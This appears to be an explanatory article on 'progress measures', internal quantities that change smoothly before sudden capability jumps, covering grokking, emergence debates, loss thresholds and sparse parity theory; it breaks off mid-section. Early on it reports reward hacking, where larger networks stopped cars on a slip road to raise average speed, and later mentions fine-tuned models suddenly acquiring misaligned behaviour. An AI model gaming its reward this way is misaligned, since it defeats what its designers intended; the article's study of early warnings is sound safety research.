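# Continuous progress measures: looking for smooth internal precursors of sudden changes in neural networks

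## What is a progress measure, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A progress measure is a number, computed from a neural network's internals during training, that changes gradually before the network's visible behaviour changes abruptly. It must also be causally linked to the change, meaning that it tracks something that helps produce the new behaviour. The idea dates from 2022 and belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Researchers hope to use progress measures to explain sudden gains in ability and, if possible, anticipate them.

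A neural network consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. At each training step, an algorithm runs the network on a batch of examples and shifts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. Since each shift is small, one might expect the network's ability to grow slowly too, and often it does.

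In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to divide modulo 97. This is arithmetic on the whole numbers from 0 to 96 that wraps round at 97, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol that carried no information about its size. It was trained on half of all possible equations and tested on the other half. Within 1,000 steps it answered nearly all the training equations correctly. On the unseen ones it showed very little ability until about step 100,000, and it came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this late generalisation grokking. They left out weight decay, a common pressure towards small weights, to show how late it can come. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 50,000 would reasonably have concluded that the network had memorised its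 examples and would never generalise.

Harmful behaviour can emerge in the same way as arithmetic. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied reward hacking, in which a program trained to earn a reward exploits a gap between that reward and what its designers wanted. In one of their simulations, a program controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars into traffic. Larger networks stopped them on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway could keep moving fast. Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards. In five cases the outcome the designers wanted got worse as the networks grew, and in four of those it did so suddenly, with "little prior warning". Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic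 Interpretability*, cite this work as evidence that 30% more parameters can be enough to cause reward hacking.

Pan and colleagues tried to address this problem by watching behaviour more closely, using detectors that compare a suspect program's actions with those of a trusted one. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. They also warned that extending a visible trend would miss some cases, and called for interpretability methods that could pick out new behaviours before they dominate performance, which is what people want progress measures to do.

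### The working vocabulary

Loss and accuracy both measure how well a network performs. The loss is the number that training reduces. For a network that assigns probabilities to possible answers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the right one. Spreading the probability evenly over 97 answers gives a loss of ln 97, about 4.6, and complete confidence in the right answer gives zero. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the right answer gets the highest probability, so it doesn't change when the right answer becomes more probable but still isn't the most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that a smoothly rising score can look like a jump when a test records only whether it has crossed a threshold. Some sudden changes may be only an effect of this kind of measurement. The division network is harder to explain this way, because its loss on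 unseen equations got worse from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it improved. A stretch in which loss or accuracy barely changes is called a plateau.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training so that researchers can study the run later. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, which are the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training again with a new seed is therefore the closest researchers can get to repeating the experiment. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. One of the tasks was simple repetition. Given the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the model should continue with 9.

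Pythia models are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and moves information between them through attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and draws information mainly from those with high weights. People can often tell what a head does from its weights. In the repetition task, Baherwani and colleagues found one head that had learned to give high weight to the previous token and another that gave high weight to the token to be copied, and the model needed both. Components that together carry out an identifiable computation, as these two heads do, are called a circuit.

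To establish that a component matters, researchers have to interfere with it. In an ablation, they remove or replace part of the computation and see what the network can no longer do. Nanda and colleagues, for instance, worked out how small transformers add numbers modulo 113, removed the components they had identified, and saw performance fall to chance. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it produces on the way to an answer. Probes give weaker evidence than ablations because a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

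### Training time and model size

"Emergence" has two meanings in this literature. Emergence in training means that a network gains an ability it lacked at an earlier checkpoint, as in the division example. Emergence with scale means that a larger model has an ability that smaller models lack, as with the cars on the slip road. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two well-known examples of emergence with scale: arithmetic from a few worked examples, which appeared at 13 billion parameters, and step-by-step reasoning, which appeared at around 100 billion.

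Sudden changes during training and sudden changes between model sizes call for different evidence. During training there is a single network, and its weights at step 50,001 differ only slightly from its weights at step 50,000. Even if its behaviour changes abruptly, something inside it must change by small amounts, and the open question is whether any informative number does too. No such series of small changes connects a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one, because each starts from its own random weights. Reusing the seed does not help. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the starting weights one seed produces at two sizes have no meaningful relation to each other. A number defined on a particular attention head in one model may therefore have no counterpart in the other.

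Random variation between training runs makes it even harder to interpret how performance changes with model size. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition problems of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs that handled the longer sums and another of runs that failed. As the models grew, the most common result switched from failure to success at a certain size, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. A chart with one run per size, the usual practice, can therefore show a sudden jump even when the probability of success is changing slowly. Because that probability describes many runs, it doesn't show whether any single network changed gradually inside.

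The Pythia results show how a change over training can be mistaken for a change with model size. Within a single run, Baherwani and colleagues saw the probability of the right answer stay very small and then jump between neighbouring checkpoints. Larger models made the jump earlier on average and in more of their seeds, and all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters. Someone who looked only at the final checkpoints would see an ability that appears in larger models. Part of the difference may be that training stopped before some of the smaller models made the jump.

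*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts that Du and colleagues plot abilities against pretraining loss, the loss a language model reaches in its main phase of training, instead of model size. This lets them compare a small model trained for a long time with a large one trained briefly when their losses match. They report that some abilities appear once the loss reaches a tipping point. However, the loss is one overall score, so it does not identify which internal structure was forming.

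Sudden changes during training also raise safety concerns. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes work from 2025 on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. In one set of experiments, models learned the internal directions behind misaligned behaviour within a narrow window of training steps. In another, by Arnold and Lörch, the behaviour changed well after a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training examples push on the weights.

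### Three definitions

The term "progress measure" comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which defines it as a scalar function of the training algorithm's state that is predictive of the time to successful convergence. The state here means the weights, so a measure m assigns a single number m(w) to the weights w at step t, and that number should help predict how many steps remain.

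Prediction matters here because it can test whether training is a random search. Networks learning a logical puzzle called sparse parity sat on a long plateau, which raised the suspicion that training was trying solutions at random until it hit on the right one. In a random search, the expected wait after 10,000 failed guesses is as long as it was at the start, so nothing in the current state can predict how much time remains. If some function of the weights does predict it, the search is not random and the network is making progress during the plateau.

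A year later, Nanda and colleagues described hidden progress measures as metrics that "precede and are causally linked to" the abrupt change and that vary more smoothly than it does. The causal link is the important addition, and the definition no longer includes the remaining time to success, which was central for Barak and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues note that the loss of large language models falls smoothly with model size even where benchmark scores jump, but object that this does not explain why the jumps happen. They instead worked out the circuit behind a behaviour and measured how much of that circuit was in place.

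Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, define a progress measure as a scalar computed from a model's internals that varies continuously as a mechanism forms, and that can therefore track the mechanism before the behaviour changes. They note that researchers typically derive the measure from the completed mechanism at the end of training and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Building a measure this way requires a network that already has the ability, so it is less useful to developers who want a warning before a dangerous new ability appears.

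### Four tests

These definitions give four tests for a progress measure: it should change more smoothly than the behaviour, change earlier, be causally involved in the behaviour's change, and predict that change.

We judge how smooth a progress measure is by comparing the measure with the metric that changes suddenly. If accuracy makes 90% of its rise within 2,000 steps, and the measure makes only 10% of its rise in that window, the measure is clearly smoother. The spacing of checkpoints limits this test. For most of a Pythia run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a change that takes 300 steps will look instantaneous even if it is gradual.

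The requirement that a progress measure move before the sudden change is perhaps too easy to satisfy. Nearly everything in a network starts to drift at the first training step, including quantities unrelated to the ability in question. An early movement provides lead time, the training time between an alarm and the event it forecasts, only if it is distinctive enough to set off an alarm.

The causal test applies to the structure that a progress measure tracks, because the measure itself has no effect on the network. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a component of the finished model shows that the behaviour needs that component at that checkpoint, but not that the component's formation brought the ability about. Testing the stronger claim requires intervening earlier. Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump, imposed them on the checkpoint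 just before it, and recovered most of the performance. Another way is to alter training so that the structure forms sooner or not at all, and check whether the ability also appears sooner or not at all.

For the predictive test, the forecaster has to choose the measure and the alarm level before seeing the outcome, then try them on runs that weren't used to make the choice. Some of these should be runs in which the ability never appears, so that the forecaster can measure how often the alarm is false. Few measures have been tested this way. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot predict when the change will happen, and Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective.

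An invented example shows how a measure can pass some of the tests and fail others. Suppose a small transformer learns to close four kinds of bracket. Its accuracy stays at chance, 25%, until step 40,000, then reaches 98% by step 42,000. Afterwards, a researcher finds a head that attends to the matching opening bracket, and measures the share of its attention that goes there in each saved checkpoint. The share rises steadily from 5% at step 10,000 to 60% at step 40,000 and 65% at step 42,000. Ablating the head in the finished model returns accuracy to 25%, and imposing the head's final attention pattern on the checkpoint from step 39,000 gives that checkpoint most of the ability. So far the measure has done well, because it rises smoothly before accuracy does and there is good evidence that the head is causally involved.

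The researcher then trains twenty more networks with different seeds. In all of them, some head goes through the same slow climb. In eight, accuracy stays at 25% because a later component that should use the head's output fails to form. In the other twelve, accuracy jumps when the share is anywhere from 30% to 90%. The measure therefore fails the predictive test, even though it describes a real part of the mechanism.

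Now suppose the researcher had also recorded the total size of the weights. This total also grows smoothly from the start. Scaling the weights back down to an earlier size doesn't change accuracy, so the total fails the causal test. Yet in the twelve successful runs, the jump always comes within 1,000 steps of the total passing a certain value, and in the eight failures, the total levels off below that value. The total therefore gives a much better warning than the earlier measure, at least while the training recipe stays the same. A different learning rate, the setting that controls how far the weights move at each step, could break the pattern, and the researcher would have no reason to expect this from what is known about the mechanism.

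## Does the jump disappear when a model's outputs are scored more finely?

Many of the best-known jumps between model sizes disappear under finer scoring. Most benchmarks score each answer only as right or wrong, which can make a smooth improvement in the model's probabilities look sudden. On some tasks, though, a sharp bend in the curve remains whichever score researchers use.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the standard definition of emergence with scale and concluded that nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the sudden jumps come mainly from the researcher's choice of metric, and that scoring the same outputs differently makes the curve smooth and predictable.

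### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

A test might mark a model right on a two-option question whenever the model gives the correct option a probability above 0.5. If that probability is 0.42, 0.46, 0.49, 0.52 and 0.56 across five increasing model sizes, it never rises by more than 0.04 from one size to the next, but the score jumps from 0 at the third size to 1 at the fourth.

A whole benchmark will jump like this only if its questions are similarly difficult. Suppose a model's general skill rises smoothly with size, and the model answers a question correctly when its skill exceeds the question's difficulty. Accuracy then rises gradually if the difficulties vary widely, but jumps if they are close together, because the model starts answering most of the questions correctly at about the same size.

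Exact-match marking, which gives credit only for a completely correct answer, produces a jump in another way. Schaeffer and colleagues start from the finding that the loss on unseen text tends to fall smoothly as models grow. For illustration they take the loss per token to be (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the right token,

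p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose that an answer consists of L tokens, and that an error on one token makes errors on the others neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting the whole answer right is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Chance of getting all ten right (p^10) | Average number of wrong tokens |
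|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 0.0002 to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds about 0.04, roughly 190 times as much. The average number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls by 0.1 in both cases. As p rises steadily, the number of wrong tokens therefore falls steadily, while the exact-match score stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

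Small tests make the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model with a true exact-match rate of 0.001 has a better than 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, in which case a chart will show it as having no ability.

Errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gets every token right in half its sums and every token wrong in the other half has a p of 0.5, but its exact-match score is also 0.5, far above the 0.001 the formula predicts. The formula explains the shape of many published curves, but it would be poor at forecasting a particular score.

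### What happens when researchers change the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones, with two worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on plain accuracy. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as p^L implies.

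The data fit a smooth improvement, but they come from only four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the second largest. They could not show a sharp change between those two sizes.

A broader check used BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified in it by hand appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice marking and exact match. That figure would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. Better evidence comes from LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs were public. Schaeffer and colleagues picked tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice marking, rescored them with a continuous metric, and saw the jumps disappear. They also produced jumps in image networks, for which nobody had reported any, by applying sharp metrics.

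The continuous metric in the LaMDA test was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the true value, 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. A model that puts 0.25 on the right option and 0.75 on a single wrong one scores 1.125. The score can thus improve from 1.125 to 0.75 because the model has become less confident in a wrong answer, while the probability of the right answer stays at 0.25. It therefore helps to plot the probability of the right answer as well.

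Repeated sampling gives another fine-grained score when the model writes out its answer and a program can check it. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu et al., 2023) proposes PassUntil, which draws answers to the same question until one passes, then estimates the success rate from the number of draws. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the first success will come after about 10,000 draws on average, so a tenfold improvement to one in 1,000 is easy to detect. A single attempt at each of 500 questions would often give a score of zero both before and after that improvement. PassUntil needs more computation as the success rate falls. It also adds little on multiple-choice tests, because a blind guess among four options passes a quarter of the time.

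### Abilities that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

The strongest reply to Schaeffer and colleagues concerns multiple-choice tests. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports on more than 30 language models trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same architecture and tokenizer. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Du and colleagues tested the models on twelve datasets and plotted the scores against pretraining loss.

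Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so emergence during training and emergence with scale can be plotted on one axis. The number of parameters also looks less important here than it does on the usual charts.

On eight of the datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then performance began to improve. A loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.11. The four datasets were MMLU (exam questions in subjects from history to computer science), C-Eval (a Chinese counterpart to MMLU), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on any of these four.

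Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but before the threshold it was no better than the 0.75 a model would get by giving every option the same probability, so the earlier improvement doesn't show that the models were getting better at identifying the correct option.

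This result is hard to explain by the choice of metric, because neither a threshold nor p^L can flatten a probability that is really rising. But it is narrower than the word "emergence" suggests, since under finer scoring only the start of the improvement was sharp, and performance then climbed gradually. Du and colleagues applied the continuous metrics only to the multiple-choice sets, so p^L could still account for much of the flat stretch on GSM8K, which they marked by exact match. RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's, improved from the beginning, which is evidence against the idea that MMLU scores start to rise when a model learns how to answer multiple-choice questions at all. Du and colleagues think MMLU is harder than RACE, which is plausible but doesn't explain why four quite different tests should share a threshold.

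The value of 2.2 applies only to these models, since the loss depends on the training text and how it is divided into tokens. Du and colleagues also compared published results for LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, and again found that models with equal losses mostly scored alike. Those results covered question answering and common-sense reasoning, so they support using loss to compare models but don't test the threshold.

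Later work has mostly given both sides partial support. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still found emergence with a probability-based metric on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps while other irregularities remain, including the two clusters of successful and failed runs. Baherwani and colleagues also found a probability that jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, on a repetition task in Pythia.

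### Forecasting from models that are still at chance

If every available model scores at chance, neither accuracy nor the probability of the right answer gives a trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning the models on the task. A model that fails when given a few worked examples in its prompt (the few-shot setting) may succeed after training on similar examples. They found that fine-tuning moved the point of emergence towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further.

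They worked with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of language models, at 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They described performance on a task as

performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B,

where B is the score at chance, E is the pretraining loss at which performance starts to rise, and A is the steepness of the rise. While the loss is above E, the first term is zero and the score stays at B. For a model fine-tuned on D examples, they found that

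E(D) = k log(D)^α + C

fitted the position of the bend well, where k, α and C are constants to be estimated separately for each task. To predict the few-shot bend, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

In an invented example with natural logarithms, k is 0.005, α is 2 and C is 1.75. Models fine-tuned on 4,000 examples begin to improve at a loss of about 2.09, those fine-tuned on 1,000 at 1.99, and those fine-tuned on 250 at 1.90. A researcher whose best model has a loss of 1.85 can observe all three bends. Extending the curve to a prompt with five examples gives 1.76, so the researcher would expect the few-shot ability to appear in a somewhat better model than any yet trained. The prediction depends heavily on the smallest fine-tuning sets that still produce a bend, often a few hundred examples, and Snell and colleagues gave those sets more weight in the fit.

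On MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (a test of whether a sentence is grammatical), the method predicted the loss to within 0.1 of the true value, and often much closer. A 0.1 difference in loss corresponds to a change of about 10% in the typical probability of the next token. In the best cases, the prediction used only models trained with a quarter of the computing power needed to reach the point of emergence. The uncertainty estimates for MMLU and GSM8K peaked near the right value but had fairly long tails.

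This method can make forecasts that rescoring alone cannot. Its main weakness as a warning system is that someone must first identify the ability and collect examples of it. Larger open models had already passed all four tests, so the experiment could not show how often the method predicts an ability that never appears. Fine-tuning draws on what the weights already contain but also adds to it, so success afterwards doesn't show that the original checkpoint had a partly formed version of the ability.

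### The dispute over perplexity

Du and colleagues and Snell and colleagues both use pretraining loss as a proxy for a model's capability. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, brought that assumption into policy by proposing that developers use the loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, refers to perplexity, the exponential of the loss, but the published figures are for the loss itself. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that the loss measures prediction rather than success at tasks, though it tracks practical performance remarkably well.

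OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Du and colleagues similarly claim that abilities appear at particular losses, but here the abilities were matched to the losses after the fact. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

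A forecaster in 2025 who knew the exact loss threshold could still have been wrong by years about when models would reach it, because the loss later began to fall much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the first rate and less than five months at the second.

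Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports two more concerns from Anthropic: that a limit on loss would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

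The loss can miss differences in capability, as OpenAI's own models show. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and its successor o3 had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, the Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026) cites Anthropic's figures, which give GPT-4.5 a loss of 0.876, lower than o3's value of just over 0.90, but a capability score of only 137. Ranking these two models by loss would put the less capable one first.

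Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much open-weight models improve without a lower loss. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on a general capability index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%, came without any improvement in loss. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages or miscellaneous text instead of code, which eases the worry that OpenAI's choice of code had distorted its curve. It is unknown whether the same proportion holds for the leading closed models.

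Perplexity is also hard to compare between different companies' models because, as Mowshowitz points out, different training data and different ways of dividing text into tokens produce different scores. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how perplexity could mislead. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text.

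This is consistent with the result of Du and colleagues, who compared models trained on the same text without reinforcement learning, though it limits where a loss threshold can serve as a warning. The loss is a good guide to general ability within one family of pretrained models, but a developer who watches only the loss will miss abilities that models gain in later training.

### What the scores leave unexplained

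A score can improve smoothly even when the model learns abruptly. If a thousand skills each appear suddenly, at different model sizes, their average will rise gradually. Token edit distance on four-digit sums is this kind of average. It combines digits that need a carry with digits that don't, so it could improve steadily even if the model learned to carry all at once.

Different internal changes can also produce the same curve. A model might improve at addition by memorising more sums or by applying a general method more reliably, and the probability of a correct digit could rise at the same rate in both cases. The two changes could still lead to different results on longer numbers.

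Finer scoring can even make a forecast worse. In the division network that Power and colleagues trained, the loss on unseen equations is a more sensitive score than accuracy, but it rose for most of the plateau. Someone extrapolating from it would have expected the network to keep getting worse, even though it eventually found the solution.

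## How can training move steadily while loss and accuracy stand still?

Training can strengthen the right weights long before they are strong enough to change a network's answers. The clearest demonstration is sparse parity, the task for which Barak and colleagues introduced the term "progress measure". The task is simple enough that they could derive part of the hidden progress mathematically.

### A puzzle with no partial credit

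The input is a string of n random bits, each either +1 or −1. The label is the product of the bits at k fixed, secret positions, so it is +1 if an even number of those bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. The network is trained on strings and their labels, without being told which positions matter. If n is 50 and k is 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

Suppose the hidden positions are 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. It predicts x₁x₂x₄ when the label is x₁x₂x₃. Multiplying the prediction by the label gives +1 when the prediction is right and −1 when it is wrong. Any bit squared is 1, so this product is x₃x₄, which is +1 exactly half the time. The learner has two of the three positions right but still scores 50%, the same as a learner with none, so accuracy can't be used to get from a bad guess to a better one.

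This makes the puzzle hard for any method that uses only noisy averages of the data, as gradient descent essentially does. Such a method needs on the order of n^k averages, which is not much better than trying every set of positions.

Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of small network on puzzles with 10 to 30 bits and two to four hidden positions. They drew fresh random examples at every step, so the networks could not succeed by memorising. With the best of four learning rates, every kind solved every size of puzzle in at least a fifth of the runs. Most error curves sat near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly. (When the experimenters used a small fixed set of examples instead, some runs showed grokking.)

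### The signal in the first gradient

Accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong, but the gradient reflects partial progress. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and training uses it to move every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

Barak and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. This rule is called a ReLU. All the weights start at 1, and the loss is minus the label times the output, so it is low when the two agree. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient for weight i is

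−E[ y · xᵢ · M(x) ],

where E means the average, y is the label, and M(x) is 1 if most of the bits are +1 and 0 otherwise (n is odd, so there are no ties).

If i is a hidden position, xᵢ already appears in the label y, so the two copies cancel and y · xᵢ is a product of k − 1 bits. For any other position, it is a product of k + 1 bits. The gradient therefore depends on how strongly these products correlate with M, and the shorter product correlates more strongly.

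With five bits and two hidden positions, the product for a hidden position is the other hidden bit, which averages 3/16 when multiplied by M. For any other position, it is a product of three bits, which averages −1/16 when multiplied by M. The first training step therefore raises each relevant weight by three times as much as it lowers each irrelevant one. This does not improve the neuron's answers, and a single ReLU neuron could not compute the parity anyway, but the gradient has separated the hidden positions from the rest.

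Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. For a function f and a set of positions T, the Fourier coefficient f̂(T) is the average of f(x) times the product of the bits in T. The function has a Fourier gap of γ at the hidden set S if

|f̂(S⁻)| ≥ |f̂(S⁺)| + γ

for every set S⁻ made by removing one position from S and every set S⁺ made by adding one. In the five-bit example, f is M and the gap is 3/16 − 1/16, or 1/8.

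The gap γ shrinks as the puzzle grows, roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2) for this neuron. The random error in an average over B examples shrinks as 1/√B, so seeing the gap clearly takes about 1/γ² examples, or roughly n^(k−1). The signal is present from the first step, but it is weak, so training has to add it up over many examples.

For a two-layer ReLU network, Barak and colleagues proved that this process leads to a solution. The proof requires starting weights of exactly +1 or −1, an even k, and about n^k examples in each batch, enough for the hidden positions to stand out after a single step. The experiments succeeded under much looser conditions, including batches of one example. The proof doesn't cover such small batches, where the signal has to build up over many steps while the weights, and therefore the gradient, keep changing. The numerical evidence is still encouraging. In small networks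 with other starting weights, the gaps were often about as large as in the proven case. For a neuron with a sine-wave response, the gap grew during training, which the theory does not explain.

### From steady growth to a sudden jump

To follow a whole training run exactly, Barak and colleagues simplified the network. They split the inputs into k equal blocks, each with one hidden position. The network computes a weighted sum for each block and multiplies the sums. On average, the gradient for every irrelevant weight is exactly zero, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights.

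With three blocks and every relevant weight starting at 1, the three weights stay equal, and each obeys

dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t).

The weight doubles by t = 0.5, reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and goes to infinity at t = 1.

The irrelevant weights don't move, but they still affect the answer. In a block of 100 inputs, 99 weights of +1 or −1 multiply random bits, and their sum is typically about √99, or roughly 10, in either direction. Until the relevant weight is about that large, the other weights often decide the sign of the block's sum. Approximating that random sum by a normal distribution gives these accuracies:

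| Share of the time to blow-up | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |
| 97% | 30 | 99.6% |

Accuracy rises by 0.2 percentage points in the first half of the run and by about 40 points between 80% and 95% of the way through. The weights follow the same equation throughout, and nothing special happens to them between these two periods.

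The plateau theorem generalises this. With k blocks of m inputs each, and k at least 3, the network spends at least a fraction 1 − O(m^(1−k/2)) of the run with an error of 49% or more. The O notation omits a constant factor that matters for small puzzles. With three blocks of 100 inputs, accuracy passes 51% about 71% of the way through the run; with 10,000 inputs per block, it does so about 97% of the way through. More hidden positions also lengthen the plateau. With four blocks, the equation becomes dw/dt = w³, and the weight reaches 10 only after 99% of the time has passed.

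The theorem is about the error rate, not the loss. In this simplified network, the average loss is −w³, so it falls from −1 to −8 in the first half of the run and reaches −1,000 at the 90% mark. This early drop would look flat only on a chart scaled to fit the later values. In the experiments with ordinary networks and a standard loss, the loss also plateaued.

In the simplified network, the relevant weight, w, is close to an ideal progress measure because it moves from the start and produces the eventual success. It also gives the time remaining, which is exactly 1/w when k is 3. Like accuracy, w rises sharply near the end, but 1/w falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. However, picking out the right weights requires knowing the hidden positions, which amounts to having already solved the puzzle.

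### Is the network just getting lucky?

Barak and colleagues checked in several ways whether training was only a random search. The first success in such a search is most likely to come on the first try, and less likely to come on each later one. In a million training runs, none succeeded near the start.

Training runs that started from the same weights but used different random examples took similar amounts of time, whereas runs from different starting weights varied widely. If training were a search driven by the randomness of the examples, its duration would also vary widely between runs with the same starting weights.

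If each neuron were searching separately, a network with a thousand times as many neurons should also finish training about a thousand times sooner. Barak and colleagues tried up to three million neurons and found that training time levelled off as width increased. The extra neurons mainly prevented very slow runs.

The networks found the hidden positions even when the experimenters flipped 49% of the labels at random, which is evidence against their having learned an efficient algebraic method such as Gaussian elimination. Gaussian elimination solves the puzzle quickly when every label is correct, but it fails when some are wrong.

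These results are strong evidence against blind search, but weaker evidence that the Fourier gap drives learning in all fifteen kinds of network, because some other gradual process could pass the same checks.

### Measuring movement without knowing the answer

Barak and colleagues also tried a measure that does not require the hidden positions. It is the largest distance that any single weight has moved from its starting value:

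ρ(t) = maxᵢ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|.

The reasoning treats each weight as a random walk. If the gradient consistently pushes a weight in one direction by β per step, the push adds up to βt after t steps. Random variation between batches, of size σ per step, adds up to only about σ√t. Suppose β is 0.001 and σ is 0.02. After 100 steps, the push has moved the weight by 0.1 and the noise by about 0.2, so the push is hard to see. After 10,000 steps, the push has moved it by 10 and the noise by about 2.

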